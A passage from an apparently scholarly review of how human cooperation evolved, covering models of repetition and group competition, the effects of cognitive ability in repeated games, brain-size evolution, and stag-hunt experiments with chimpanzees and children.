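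Handley and Mathew then presented people with 16 imaginary situations in which someone could help or harm a stranger. People were more willing to endorse cooperation when the stranger came from a culturally similar group. An increase in F<sub>ST</sub> from 0.05 to 0.15 nearly halved the predicted chance that people would endorse cooperation. Differences in norms about raiding were the strongest predictor, as we might expect if groups compete by raiding each other's herds.

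Cultural group selection predicts this pattern, but other explanations are possible. Groups that trade and cooperate may come to share norms as a result. Distance could also matter, because groups that live farther apart tend to differ more. Handley and Mathew found no significant effect of distance after accounting for culture, but distance and culture were so highly correlated (0.93) that their effects are hard to separate. Norms about raiding are better evidence because they were less correlated with distance (0.63). The Rendille were an exception. They endorsed cooperation with the Samburu more often than with another Rendille clan, probably because they are a small, militarily weak group that needs Samburu friendship.

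Cultural difference doesn't have to produce hostility. *The Evolutionary-Ecological Basis of Xenophilia*, a 2026 review, gives the example of neighbouring bonobo groups that prefer different prey but still tolerate each other. Beheim and Bell add that people may benefit from being generous to culturally different neighbours who have useful things to trade or can help in a bad year. Whether cultural distance makes cooperation harder therefore depends on what the groups want from each other.

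### Why repetition can fail on its own

Most models of group competition leave out repeated interaction within groups, although people who live together meet again and again. *Super-additive cooperation* (Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues, 2024) models group competition and repeated interaction separately and together. In its game, two players each start a round with one unit. The first mover gives any part of it to the second mover, who then gives any part of his own unit in return. Each transfer doubles. If both give everything, each ends the round with 2 units instead of 1.

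A strategy consists of an opening transfer and a rule for responding to the partner's last transfer. A player who escalates gives more than he received whenever he can, and two such players end up giving everything. A player who de-escalates gives less than he received, and two such players end up giving nothing. Ambiguous reciprocity means answering a small transfer with a larger one and a large transfer with a smaller one. For example, a player might give 0.3 after receiving nothing and 0.7 after receiving a full unit, with his response rising linearly in between. Two players who follow this rule settle on giving 0.5.

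With repetition alone, cooperation lasted only when the modellers ruled out ambiguous reciprocity. When they allowed it, cooperative strategies often spread but never persisted. Increasing the rounds from 100 to 1,000 made little difference, and cooperation stayed very low even when transfers quadrupled instead of doubling.

Cooperation collapses because players' responses to empty transfers can drift. Once everyone escalates and opens with a full transfer, nobody receives less than a full unit, so selection can't act on how a player would respond to an empty transfer.

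A calculation for a very long game shows the danger. Suppose everybody would answer a full transfer with 1 and an empty one with 0.3. A mutant who answers a full transfer with only 0.9 ends up giving about 0.83 per round and receiving 0.88 before doubling. His net gain is 0.93, less than the 1 that the others earn with each other, so he dies out. But suppose the population has drifted until everyone, including the mutant, would answer an empty transfer with 0.7. The mutant then ends up giving 0.89 and receiving 0.97 before doubling, and he spreads because his net gain is 1.04.

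The mutant is an ambiguous reciprocator. In the simulations, such players invaded cooperative populations, but players who de-escalate then replaced them. We should therefore not expect to see many ambiguous reciprocators today, even if they undermined cooperation in the past. The process resembles the spread of tolerant players in a population that plays tit for tat, which also goes unnoticed until somebody exploits the tolerant players.

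### Why group competition can fail on its own

Efferson and colleagues simulated populations of 40 groups of 24 members, with either 8 or 16 members of each group migrating every generation. When groups competed, everyone also played with a partner from another group and could treat that partner differently from one in their own group. They ran 50 populations for each of 936 combinations of migration, possible strategies and several other conditions.

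With group competition but no repeated play, cooperation within groups evolved only if three conditions all held:

- Only 8 members of each group migrated, so that groups stayed different enough.
- The group with more resources was very likely to win a contest.
- Migration happened before people played the game. If it happened afterwards, migrants carried the gains from cooperation to other groups, including rivals.

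A cooperative group can also gain little from winning. When it defeats a rival, a copy of the winner takes the rival's place. If groups never move, the winner may face its own copy in the next generation, and neither has an advantage. Efferson and colleagues therefore argue that even accurate figures for early warfare could not show how strongly it favoured cooperation. We would also need to know which groups fought each other and who died.

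### Why the two work better together

| What the model includes | Behaviour towards the player's own group | Behaviour towards other groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repetition only | Small opening transfers and de-escalation | Small opening transfers and de-escalation, as in one-shot play |
| Group competition only | Usually small opening transfers and de-escalation | Small opening transfers and de-escalation |
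| Both | Often large opening transfers and escalation | Small opening transfers and de-escalation |

When the simulations included both mechanisms, cooperation often evolved in conditions where neither mechanism produced it alone. In many cases, cooperation was far higher than the sum of what the two produced separately, so Efferson and colleagues call the combined effect super-additive. The combination didn't always produce cooperation, but it could with high migration, and even with groups that never moved.

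Repetition creates a cooperative equilibrium that is vulnerable to drift. Competition between groups makes it more secure. If a group's members start answering large transfers with smaller ones, the group earns less and is more likely to lose to a group that still cooperates fully. Competition protects an equilibrium that already exists, as in the stag hunt, rather than offsetting a permanent disadvantage for cooperators within groups.

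This explains why small differences between groups were enough. Only about 4 to 7 per cent of the variation in strategies lay between groups in the simulations, whereas the simple rule for additive benefits would require more than 50 per cent for a one-shot transfer that doubles in value. Efferson and colleagues suggest that a dislike of inequality, or norms that people enforce by punishment, could also create a cooperative equilibrium for group competition to favour.

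Strategies towards outsiders had little effect on fitness in these simulations, so selection on them was weak. The players who evolved were uncooperative towards outsiders but gave somewhat more to outsiders who gave more.

### How far the models can be trusted

Efferson and colleagues gave repetition a favourable test in some respects. They had players meet in pairs, where reciprocity works best, and left out uncertainty about whether a relationship would last. They also reran the whole study with players who made mistakes, because mistakes can reveal how a partner would respond to a small transfer and so limit drift. The results with ambiguous strategies stayed essentially the same.

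The test was narrow in other respects, since players responded only to their partner's last transfer and couldn't leave a bad partner. Being able to leave increased cooperation in the model of Graser and colleagues. It might also protect cooperators from ambiguous reciprocators, but finding out would require adding that option to the same game.

Efferson and colleagues reject the claim that repetition alone is enough to sustain cooperation, but their evidence is strongest for help that comes in degrees, for which they give food sharing and childcare as examples. It is weaker for all-or-nothing choices, such as whether a flycatcher comes to mob an owl at a neighbour's nest. In Murase and Baek's simulations, where repetition alone could sustain cooperation, players either helped or didn't, so nobody could give slightly less than they had received. Glynatsi, McAvoy and Hilbe (2024), in *Evolution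 of reciprocity with limited payoff memory*, also note that models of direct reciprocity often make strong assumptions about what people remember.

The two studies agree more closely about groups. When Murase and Baek divided their population into groups, the most successful strategies were "friendly rivals", which cooperate fully with each other but never let a partner earn more than they do. Players had to avoid being exploited within their group, but a group had to cooperate for other groups to imitate it. Friendly rivals met both requirements, although they make up fewer than one in a million of the possible strategies with a three-round memory. The groups in this model competed only through imitation, so the benefit of combining repeated interaction with group structure doesn't depend on war.

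### The experiment in Papua New Guinea

Efferson and colleagues compared their predictions with the behaviour of the Ngenika and the Perepka, two groups of farmers in the Western Highlands of Papua New Guinea. The groups lived about 30 kilometres apart and knew of each other, but nobody remembered any fighting between them. State institutions had little influence in the area, so people relied mainly on local norms and relationships.

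The participants played the same game once, with real money. Each player received five kina, about half of a high daily wage for casual work. The first mover could give any whole number of kina, and the experimenter doubled the amount. Before learning the amount, the second mover said how much he or she would return for each possible transfer. Players knew which group their partner came from but not who the partner was.

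First movers gave more to members of their own group than to outsiders, with 6.27 times the odds of giving more than any particular amount. If half of them gave at least three kina to outsiders, for example, about 86 per cent would give at least that much to their own group. Second movers returned more when they had received more, and they were more generous to their own group whatever the amount received. They escalated with members of their own group and de-escalated with outsiders, the pattern that evolved when the model combined repetition with group competition.

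The match is impressive because the model predicted how people would respond to each transfer as well as whom they would favour. But the study had only about 70 first movers, all from two groups in one region, and the behaviour could have other origins. People may have learned local norms about how to treat members of their own group, or may have trusted those members more because they knew how they usually behave. To separate these explanations from an inherited tendency, researchers would need to compare societies with different histories of group competition and measure what players expected as well as what they gave.

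## Cognitive ability as a cause of cooperation

An animal that returns favours has to know which companions have helped it and care enough about later meals to give up part of today's. Humans are unusually good at remembering and planning, so intelligence may help to explain why they cooperate so much. This could mean that reciprocity requires mental abilities most animals lack, that more intelligent people cooperate more when they deal with each other repeatedly, or that humans became intelligent because cooperation favoured intelligence. These claims need different evidence, and any of them could be true without the others.

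### The mental demands of reciprocity

Stevens and Hauser argued in 2004 that reciprocity is rare among animals because it requires so many abilities. An animal must remember what each partner did, compare what it gave with what it got, wait for repayment and resist immediate gains. It must also notice cheats and respond to them. An animal that lacks even one of these abilities might fail to reciprocate.

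An impatient player who values benefits in the next round at half their present worth should act as if another meeting were half as likely. Suppose that helping lowers a player's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 3, so that cooperating with a trigger player is worthwhile if δ is at least one third. If the true δ is 0.9, the impatient player should treat it as 0.45 and still cooperate. If he values the next round at only a quarter of its worth, he should treat δ as 0.225 and defect. The blue jays described earlier, which cooperated more reliably when defecting didn't bring food sooner, fit this pattern.

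Memory limits people too. In 2011 Jeffrey Stevens and colleagues showed people a series of partners who cooperated or defected, and later asked what each had done. People were wrong in 10 to 24 per cent of trials, and more often when they had more partners to keep track of. In the researchers' simulations, strategies such as tit for tat couldn't maintain cooperation with that many errors. In 1998 Manfred Milinski and Claus Wedekind had students play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and made some play a card-matching memory game between rounds. Most students who played without interruption used something like win-stay, lose-shift. Those with the extra task tended towards a forgiving tit for tat, which requires remembering only the partner's last move.

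When their memory was busy, these students kept reciprocating but used a simpler rule. Other animals may do the same. Trivers suggested in 1971 that emotions guide human reciprocity. People feel more grateful the more help they have received, and guilt discourages them from cheating. Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal later distinguished calculated reciprocity, in which an animal keeps count of favours, from attitudinal reciprocity, in which it only needs to remember whether a partner was nice last time.

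Norway rats seem to show attitudinal reciprocity. They return help after delays of up to six days, but they respond to their last encounter with a partner and don't match the amount they received. Vampire bats don't match amounts either. Their exchanges balance only over long periods, and mostly between bats that often roost together. If a bat grows attached to companions that feed it, and feeds those it is attached to, favours will roughly even out without the bat keeping count.

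Reciprocity in general therefore doesn't require much intelligence, since even plants cut off resources to unhelpful root bacteria. More demanding forms, such as keeping track of dozens of partners or trading different kinds of help over years, may be beyond most animals. *Coevolution of cooperation, causal cognition and mindreading* (2010) suggests that cooperators also have trouble finding each other, because it is hard to tell who intends to cooperate when others have a reason to pretend. Remembering past favours doesn't help with this until a partner has had a chance to cheat.

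### Test scores and cooperation

In 2008 Garett Jones pooled repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments run at American universities between 1959 and 2003. Students cooperated 5 to 8 per cent more often for each additional 100 points in their university's average score on the SAT, an admissions test.

The comparison has obvious weaknesses. Universities with higher scores also tend to have richer students, and students at some universities may know or trust each other better than students at others. The experiments used different payoffs and numbers of rounds, and a university's average score may not describe the few students who took part. Omar Al-Ubaydli, Jones and Jaap Weel avoided some of these problems in 2016 by testing the players themselves. In a ten-round dilemma, pairs with a higher average score on Raven's matrices, a test in which people complete visual patterns, cooperated more.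 The combination of players mattered, since a player's own score didn't predict how often he cooperated.

In *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2016, final version 2019), Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos went further by controlling who played whom. Students at the University of Warwick took Raven's test and returned two days later to play repeated games for 45 minutes, changing partners after each game. In the main sessions, the researchers separated students with higher scores from those with lower scores without telling them why. Almost none of the students they asked afterwards had guessed the reason. In total, 792 people took part, including those in sessions that grouped people by personality or did not sort them.

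The researchers used four games: a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt, a form of the snowdrift game, and a game like that of the two friends who prefer different pubs. Each had a δ of 0.75. The prisoner's dilemma had the same payoffs as the most generous version in Dal Bó and Fréchette's experiment.

| Game | Best arrangement for the pair | Immediate effect of breaking it | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
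| Prisoner's dilemma | Both cooperate and get 48 | Gain of 2 | Cooperation reached 80 to 90% in higher-scoring groups and stayed at about 40% in lower-scoring ones |
| Snowdrift game | Both compromise and get 48 | Gain of 4 | Compromise rose in higher-scoring groups and fell in lower-scoring ones |
| Stag hunt | Both hunt stag and get 48 | Loss of 23 | Both kinds of group soon hunted stag and kept doing so |
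| Pub game | They take turns getting 48 and 25 | Loss of 25 or 48 | Both coordinated about equally often, but higher-scoring groups took turns more |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the more able and less able groups cooperated about equally in the first few games, but after that the more able groups cooperated more. Both gave similar answers when asked whether they cooperated because it was right or because it made them feel nice. The more able students therefore learned to cooperate as they played, and don't seem to have been kinder to begin with.

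### Why ability matters in some games and not others

A player who defects against a cooperating partner in this dilemma gets 50 points instead of 48. If the partner then defects for the rest of the game, the player gets 25 points instead of 48 in each later round. At a δ of 0.75, three more rounds follow on average, so the defector gains 2 points and then loses an average of 69. Cooperation is the better choice, but the player has to remember the later loss every time he sees the small immediate gain.

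The stag hunt has no such conflict. A player who leaves a partner hunting stag loses 23 points immediately, so even someone who considers only the current round makes the right choice. Taking turns in the pub game is harder to work out than hunting stag together, which may be why the higher-scoring groups took turns more often. But a player who stops taking turns also loses points immediately, and once students had started to alternate, the higher- and lower-scoring groups kept doing so about equally well.

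Proto and colleagues connect the failures in the dilemma with what psychologists call goal neglect, in which people know a rule but don't apply it. In an experiment by John Duncan and colleagues, people saw pairs of letters and numbers and had to read out any letter on the right. A minus sign was the cue to switch to the left. People with lower test scores more often ignored the sign, even though they could say what it meant.

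Students with lower scores were also more likely to defect just after both players had cooperated. Defecting at that point is not profitable against any of the strategies that students commonly used. Scores had a similar effect in the snowdrift game but no significant effect on the equivalent mistakes in the stag hunt and the pub game. This pattern is the best evidence that ability works by helping people keep to a plan, because a general difference in attention should have shown up in all four games.

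Small differences in consistency can have large effects on a group, because reciprocity earns less when more players defect. In the last five games of the dilemma, about 44 per cent of players in lower-scoring groups always defected, although a reciprocal strategy such as tit for tat would have earned 28 per cent more. Faster players got more practice because they finished more games in 45 minutes, but this doesn't explain the whole difference between groups. After equal numbers of rounds, 43 per cent of players in the lower-scoring groups always defected, compared with 21 per cent in the higher-scoring ones. A student with any given score lost an estimated three points or so a round by being in a lower-scoring group.

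Students who scored high on agreeableness, which includes trust and concern for others, cooperated about 10 per cent more in the first round, but most of this difference disappeared with experience. Groups of highly conscientious students cooperated less than other groups, apparently because they were more cautious about the risk of cooperating alone.

The experiment doesn't show that raising people's intelligence would make them cooperate more, since the researchers couldn't assign ability at random. People with higher scores may also be more patient, for example, which could explain why they cooperated more. Even the lower-scoring groups were university students, so the results are weak evidence of how whole societies differ.

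### What happens in mixed groups

People seldom meet only others of similar ability, so *Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2022) compared groups separated by ability with mixed groups, using the same prisoner's dilemma with 214 people in Heidelberg. Over the first 20 games, higher-scoring groups cooperated about 10 per cent more than mixed groups, and lower-scoring groups about 22 per cent less. The higher-scoring groups then lost their lead over the mixed groups, but the lower-scoring groups continued to cooperate less.

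The Warwick result held in another country, though cooperation in the lower-scoring groups rose further than it had at Warwick. Cooperation in such groups evidently need not stay at 40 per cent. Average earnings were higher in mixed groups than in separated ones, because less able players gained more from mixing than more able players lost.

In mixed groups, the more able players became less likely to cooperate again after a partner had defected against them. Proto and colleagues explain this with a model in which players sometimes lose their place in a strategy, for instance by forgetting that they should be cooperating. In the model, harsher strategies are more successful when these errors are more frequent.

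In a simplified calculation with a δ of 0.75, two trigger players who never make mistakes cooperate for four rounds on average. If each has a one in ten chance of wrongly switching to defection after every round, cooperation lasts about two and a half rounds, and if the chance is one in four, about 1.7 rounds. Such errors reduce what trigger players can earn from each other, but they don't affect a player who always defects, because he has no plan to lose track of.

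The estimated errors fit the model, since they were more common among players with lower scores and became rarer with practice. But errors don't always make people harsher. In experiments by Drew Fudenberg and colleagues, the computer sometimes changed a player's choice at random, and players became more forgiving. They may have seen no point in punishing a mistake that the partner couldn't have avoided.

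### Could cooperation have made us intelligent?

The human brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's weight but uses about a fifth of its oxygen, so a larger brain must have benefited those who had it, or come along with something else that did. In *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence*, McNally, Brown and Jackson (2012) tested whether that benefit could come from being better at deciding when to cooperate.

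Each simulated population had 50 individuals, and each individual had a neural network, a set of connected units that turns inputs into a decision. After every round, the network received both players' payoffs and produced a probability of cooperating in the next round. Some units did calculations, and others stored earlier results as memory. Mutations could add or remove units, up to ten of each kind, and every unit reduced the individual's fitness. An individual with none of these units could only cooperate every time or defect every time.

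The researchers ran the simulation ten times each for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and a repeated snowdrift game, with 50,000 generations per run. Networks evolved that behaved like tit for tat or win-stay, lose-shift, often with a longer memory. Selection for intelligence was strongest when cooperation was starting to rise above the level expected in a single game. Defecting against everyone takes no intelligence, but telling partners apart becomes useful when some cooperate and others don't.

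Cooperation didn't rise steadily with intelligence. Populations with larger networks cooperated somewhat less on average in the prisoner's dilemma and very slightly more in the snowdrift game, and their cooperation varied more widely in both games. As in Nowak and Sigmund's simulations, unconditional helpers spread when reciprocators succeeded, and defectors then returned. The network simulations support the claim that cooperation can select for intelligence, but they give little reason to think intelligence then keeps cooperation going.

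### When clever helpers produce more

In McNally and colleagues' model, intelligence improves decisions about whom to help. It can also make help more productive, for example if hunters can predict where an animal will run. *The coevolution of cooperation and cognition in humans* (dos Santos and West, 2018) suggests that this could have changed the game our ancestors were playing. Cooperation would have started among relatives, intelligence would have made it more productive, and eventually people would have benefited from cooperating with non-relatives too.

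Suppose that ten people share equally whatever they produce. A helper who gives up 0.5 to produce 2 gets back only 0.2, so he is better off not helping, as in a prisoner's dilemma. If his companions have a relatedness to him of one quarter, his own share counts fully and each of the nine other shares counts as a quarter, for a total of 0.65. This is more than the 0.5 he gives up, so selection favours helping.

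Now suppose an individual gives up 0.3 to be intelligent, and intelligence lets a helper produce 6 instead of 2. Intelligence spreads easily among relatives who already cooperate. Once everyone has it, a helper gets back 0.6 from his own contribution, which is more than the 0.5 he gives up by helping. The additional output brings him 0.4, which is more than the 0.3 he gives up to be intelligent. Cooperation and intelligence both remain worthwhile even if the group's members stop being related, so the prisoner's dilemma has become a harmony game.

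In this example, intelligence must more than double a helper's output, from 2 to above 5. Less improvement is needed if clever people are especially productive together. If working with other clever people multiplies everyone's output by about 1.65, a clever helper needs to produce only slightly more than 3 before that multiplication. But these gains from working together can't start the process, because the first clever individual has no clever partners.

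Group size also matters. With an output of 6, a helper recovers his cost only if the group has fewer than 12 members, because a larger group leaves him too small a share. The model can therefore explain stable cooperation more easily in a hunting party than in a large society. Shared knowledge is an exception, since everyone can use a new way of making a tool without dividing it up.

dos Santos and West propose a test of the special gains from clever partners, which is whether ten skilled hunters succeed more than twice as often as five. Researchers would have to allow for the fact that people in small parties may find it easier to slack unseen. The order of events is plausible, but the model shows only that it could have happened.

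### Hunting and fighting

In *Collective action and the collaborative brain*, Gavrilets (2015) asked which joint activities would favour the ability to work together. He measured this ability with a number, α. A group of n people who each make an effort x achieves n<sup>α</sup>x. If α is 0, eight people achieve no more than one. If it is 1, their efforts add up, and if it is above 1, they achieve more than the sum. Everyone shares the benefits equally, so people can free-ride.

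In tasks such as hunting or defence against predators, success depends on how much the group achieves in total. Let b be what success is worth to each member, c the cost of a unit of effort, and X₀ the group effort that gives an even chance of success. People make an effort only if

(b / cX₀) × n<sup>α − 1</sup> > 1.

For a group of eight in which b is half of cX₀, α has to be above 4/3, which means that eight people must achieve more together than 16 would if their efforts simply added up. Below that level nobody makes an effort, so better teamwork has no benefit. Hunting can therefore improve an ability that people already have, but it seldom creates that ability in the first place.

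Conflict between groups has a different effect, because a group only has to do better than its rivals. Even if everyone makes little effort, a slightly better-organised group takes more territory or food and leaves more descendants. Let s be the share of fitness that each unit of α costs. Gavrilets's approximation for the level that evolves is

α = 1/s − (n − 1)/ln n.

In a group of eight with s at 0.2, α reaches about 1.6, so eight people together achieve as much as 30 working separately. If s were 0.3, or if the group had 16 members, the ability would not evolve. Gavrilets concludes that the ability probably evolved first through conflict between groups, and that people later used and improved it in tasks such as hunting.

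Gavrilets's model makes the strong assumption that groups survive in proportion to their success in fighting other groups. Researchers dispute how common deadly conflict was among early hunter-gatherers (see the previous section). dos Santos and West add that members of Gavrilets's clever groups are still tempted to free-ride, so their cooperation might not last if conflict became rarer. In dos Santos and West's own model, helping eventually benefits the helper even without rival groups.

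The ability to make joint decisions may help cooperation even without fighting or greater productivity. Angus and Newton (2020), in *Collaboration leads to cooperation on sparse networks*, simulated 32 people playing a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours. Up to five connected people could sometimes change their moves together if none of them would lose by it. In the main version, a cooperator loses 1 per neighbour and gives each neighbour 3. If three defectors who are all neighbours of each other start cooperating together, each receives 6 from the other two, so none is worse off unless he has more than six neighbours. Cooperation exceeded 70 per cent in some simulations where people had few neighbours, but disappeared where they had many. Any of the three can gain by later defecting alone, so cooperation lasts only if people keep making such agreements.

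### What brain size suggests

If cooperation drove the growth of human intelligence, it should help explain why our brains became so large. Researchers have often compared species to see whether those that live in larger groups have larger brains. Such comparisons can't show whether living in large groups favoured bigger brains or bigger brains made large groups possible.

*Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution* (González-Forero and Gardner, 2018) instead models how a female should divide her energy between her brain, her reproductive system and the rest of her body as she grows up. A larger brain uses more energy but stores more skills for getting food. She may face four kinds of challenge: alone against nature, with a partner against nature, alone against another individual, or with a partner against another pair. González-Forero and Gardner varied the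 mix of challenges and compared the brains and bodies that evolved in the model with real ones.

The mixture of challenges that best matched modern humans was 60 per cent alone against nature, 30 per cent with a partner against nature and 10 per cent with one pair against another. It produced an adult brain of about 1.3 kilograms, close to the real figure. Cooperation was part of this mixture but didn't cause the brain growth. Increasing its share made brains smaller, because individuals could rely on a partner's skills and invest less in their own. Competition between individuals produced either brains too large for their bodies or no investment in brains.

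The result conflicts with the idea that cooperation and intelligence drove each other upwards, largely because the modellers make different assumptions about partners. González-Forero and Gardner's model assumes that a skilled partner reduces the need for one's own skill, whereas dos Santos and West's assumes that clever partners can make one's own cleverness more productive. Both situations must occur. A person needs less knowledge of plants if a companion has it, but a clever plan for an ambush is more useful when the others can follow it.

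The best match also required people to keep getting much better at finding food as they learned more. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that learning from others may have made this possible. Cooperation could therefore have contributed indirectly, through teaching. The model fits adult brains better than young children's, and a good fit can't rule out other models that fit equally well.

Later work with this approach moved further from social explanations, and also from the idea that selection favoured large brains for their own sake. In *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, González-Forero attributed brain expansion to a genetic link between brain size and late-maturing ovarian follicles, through which selection for fertility enlarged the brain as a by-product. The link arose only under certain conditions, including a difficult environment and, apparently,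 culture that accumulated over generations. In *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025) report that neither cooperation nor competition causes the expansion in this model. According to a summary by the research institute KLI, confirming the by-product account would require comparing it with models in which selection favours cognition.

The case against social explanations of large brains is weaker for cooperation in raising children. Burkart, Cerrito and colleagues (2025) argue in *Cooperative Breeding as a Likely Early Catalyst of Human Evolution* that help from people other than the mother, large brains and long childhoods reinforced one another. González-Forero and Gardner note that mammals whose young receive such help tend to have larger brains, and that their model covers only cooperation between individuals of the same age. The evidence is therefore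 against cooperation between adult partners as the main cause of large brains, but it leaves open whether help with raising children made it possible to sustain them.

### Ability as a means of exploitation

Intelligence also helps people exploit cooperation. Some of McNally and colleagues' networks cooperated, then defected. Dos Santos and West mention evidence that primate species that cooperate more also deceive one another more. They also made a version of their model in which clever individuals take more than an equal share.

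In that version, intelligence can spread even if it produces nothing. Suppose again that ten unrelated people each give up 0.5 to produce 2, and that being intelligent uses up 0.3. If nobody else is intelligent, intelligence is worth having if it gets a person only about 15 per cent more than the average share. Once everyone is intelligent, the shares are equal again, but each person is left with 1.2 instead of 1.5. Intelligence hasn't made helping more worthwhile, and in a group of this size each person would still do better by stopping.

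Knowing about differences in ability can also reduce cooperation. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues found that people cooperated less in a prisoner's dilemma when they knew each other's test scores, because more able players had less trust in less able partners. In a version of the pub game where the two good outcomes were not very unequal, more able players tried to force the outcome they preferred, and the pair coordinated less well.

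Whether ability leads to cooperation therefore depends on which strategies earn more. When Proto and colleagues lowered δ from 0.75 to 0.5 at Warwick, cooperation was low in both the higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups, except in one higher-scoring session. Students in the higher-scoring groups earned about as much by always defecting as by reciprocating, and many of them defected.

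## Collaborative hunting and gathering in human origins

Being able to plan and remember favours helps people cooperate only if they have something to gain by it. In *Two Key Steps in the Evolution of Human Cooperation*, Tomasello, Melis and colleagues (2012) propose that our ancestors had a great deal to gain, because they came to depend on one another for food. Their interdependence hypothesis starts with small parties whose members all gained by finding food together, whereas most other theories start with altruism and ask how it survived. They argue that concern for others and social norms grew out of this joint search for food.

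### From foraging parties to groups with norms

The first step probably began about two million years ago, when the climate was becoming cooler and drier, and ground-living monkeys were competing with early humans for plant food. Early humans may have responded by scavenging large animals that other predators had killed. This took several people, because other meat-eaters wanted the carcass too. Scavenging later gave way to hunting and gathering in small parties. According to *The Role of Ontogeny in the Evolution of Human Cooperation* (Tomasello and Gonzalez-Cabrera, 2017), by about 400,000 years ago people had to forage together to survive, so anyone whom others refused as a partner would have gone hungry.

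The second step began about 150,000 years ago, as groups grew and competed with each other. People had to work with group members they barely knew. Shared customs made this easier, since two strangers can fish with a net together if both learned the same method. Opinions about particular partners also turned into norms that applied to everyone. For example, if the person who smokes out the bees does it badly, nobody in the party gets honey, so everybody knows how the job should be done and can blame anyone who does it wrong. Cultural group selection may then have spread the norms of the most successful groups, but people must first have been able to create norms.

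The philosopher Kim Sterelny accepts the core of the hypothesis but doubts the timing of the second step. Signs of group identity, such as regional styles, appear by perhaps 75,000 years ago, but he thinks groups were not large enough for dealings with strangers to matter until farming began. Tomasello and colleagues reply that group sizes were already approaching critical levels between 400,000 and 150,000 years ago. They estimate group size from brain size, assuming that the relationship between the two in living primates also held for early humans.

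### Why the hypothesis starts from a stag hunt

Tomasello and colleagues think prisoner's dilemmas arise only in special circumstances. Even two arrested thieves may not face one. Suppose one can only pick locks, the other can only open safes, and neither has any other way to get food. Each would starve if he went free while his partner stayed in prison, so neither has a reason to betray the other.

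In a stag hunt, by contrast, members of a foraging party must agree to give up their safe alternatives, and then divide the food so that everyone is willing to go again. Tomasello and colleagues think free-riding was a minor problem at first, because a party of two or three needed every member's help.

Sterelny thinks free-riding was a problem from early on. Even if a hunt needs everyone, each hunter would rather somebody else stood closest to the leopard. A party with nobody to spare is also unreliable. If a hunt takes five people and each does his part nine times out of ten, a party of five succeeds 59 per cent of the time and a party of six succeeds 89 per cent of the time. But in the larger party each hunter has less reason to take risks, because the others can often manage without him. The most reliable parties would therefore have had the most trouble with free-riders.

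### How dependence could produce concern

During a hunt, helping a partner benefits the helper immediately. If one hunter breaks his spear, a partner who helps repair it improves both hunters' chances. Ache foragers lend their hunting partners weapons, clear trails for them and carry their children. Someone who will need partners in the future also has a reason to help them between hunts, because he benefits if they survive.

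A hunter who helps his partners doesn't need them to return the favour. He benefits when they join later hunts, which they want to do anyway. Reciprocity has trouble explaining this kind of unconditional help. Interdependence can explain it, but is less useful for explaining help to people the helper will never need.

This kind of stake concerns reproduction, but it could have shaped motives. People who cared about their companions would have helped them without working out how useful each one was. Infants as young as 14 months fetch out-of-reach objects for adults and open doors for them, probably without calculating what they will get back. Chimpanzees sometimes give similar help, so some of this concern may be older than human foraging. Tomasello and colleagues think humans help more often and in more situations because they came to depend on each other more.

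The hypothesis also relies on partner choice to control cheats. People would have avoided anyone who took all the food or let others do the work, so a good reputation would have been necessary for survival. Because partner choice depends on past behaviour, the hypothesis is not purely mutualistic.

### Shared intention

Tomasello and colleagues say that two people chasing the same stag have a joint goal only if each intends to work with the other and both know this. They call the ability to form such goals shared intentionality. A joint goal makes it less risky to pass up a hare for the stag, because each hunter knows that the other is coming, and it commits both to continue until each has a reward. In their account, people first formed joint goals with particular partners for particular tasks. In a second step, they came to think of their whole group as "we".

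Young children seem to understand joint goals. When an adult stops partway through a shared activity, 18-month-olds try to get her to carry on, but chimpanzees raised by humans don't. Somewhat older children keep working until their partner has a reward, even if they already have their own. Three-year-olds who want to leave a joint activity often signal this first. Children can also take over a partner's role after watching it, which suggests that they understand the task as a whole.

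Chimpanzees in the Taï Forest appear to divide up roles when they hunt monkeys. One chases a monkey, others block its escape and another lies in ambush. Christophe Boesch and Hedwige Boesch thought the hunters shared a goal. Tomasello and colleagues suggest instead that each chimpanzee goes wherever it has the best chance of catching the monkey, given where the others are. Both explanations predict much the same movements, so experiments are a better test than observing hunts in the wild.

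### Chimpanzees and children hunting "stag"

In *Coordination of Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) in a Stag Hunt Game* (2011), Bullinger, Wyman and colleagues gave each chimpanzee in a pair some low-value food, the "hare". While both were eating, a better food, the "stag", appeared, which they could get only by working together. A chimpanzee that left the hare lost it for good. Both went for the stag in 91 per cent of trials, and they almost never checked on each other first. One usually went ahead and the other followed.

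In *Coordination strategies of chimpanzees and human children in a Stag Hunt game*, Duguid, Wyman and colleagues (2014) made the game riskier and compared chimpanzees with four-year-old children. They made the hare a better reward, removed or masked the sounds that showed when the stag had arrived or a partner had left, and hid the partner behind a barrier in half the trials. Ten chimpanzees played in 20 different pairings. Twenty pairs of children played the easy game, and another 24 pairs played the risky one.

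| | Chimpanzees, easy game | Chimpanzees, risky game | Children, easy game | Children, risky game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A player left the hare | 94% | 69% | 98% | 88% |
| Both left | 91% | 53% | 96% | 85% |
| Only one left | 7% | 32% | 3% | 7% |
| Somebody communicated before either left | 0% | 0% | 4% | 48% |

The children's figures for trials in which only one left can be calculated from the two rows above. In the risky game, chimpanzees that left the hare found a partner at the stag about 77 per cent of the time, compared with about 96 per cent for children. So leaving was still the better choice for a chimpanzee unless the hare was worth more than about three quarters of the stag.

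Before leaving the hare, children mostly gave information, such as "the balls are there!" (the balls contained sweets). After leaving, they mostly gave orders, such as "Hurry up!" Chimpanzees tried to get a partner's attention only after reaching the stag. *When and how do non-human great apes communicate to support cooperation?*, a 2022 review, mentions clapping, stomping and banging on the cage. The chimpanzees looked back more often in the risky game, but they did so just as often when a barrier hid the partner, so they may have been checking on the stag rather than the partner.

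The children dealt with the extra risk by telling each other what they knew, as we would expect if they were forming a joint goal. Duguid and colleagues changed the value of the hare and the information about the partner at the same time, so we can't tell which change caused the chimpanzees more trouble. The experiment suggests that communication helps in a risky stag hunt, but because the children had already learned a language, it doesn't show that risky hunts caused communication to evolve.

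### Games without instructions

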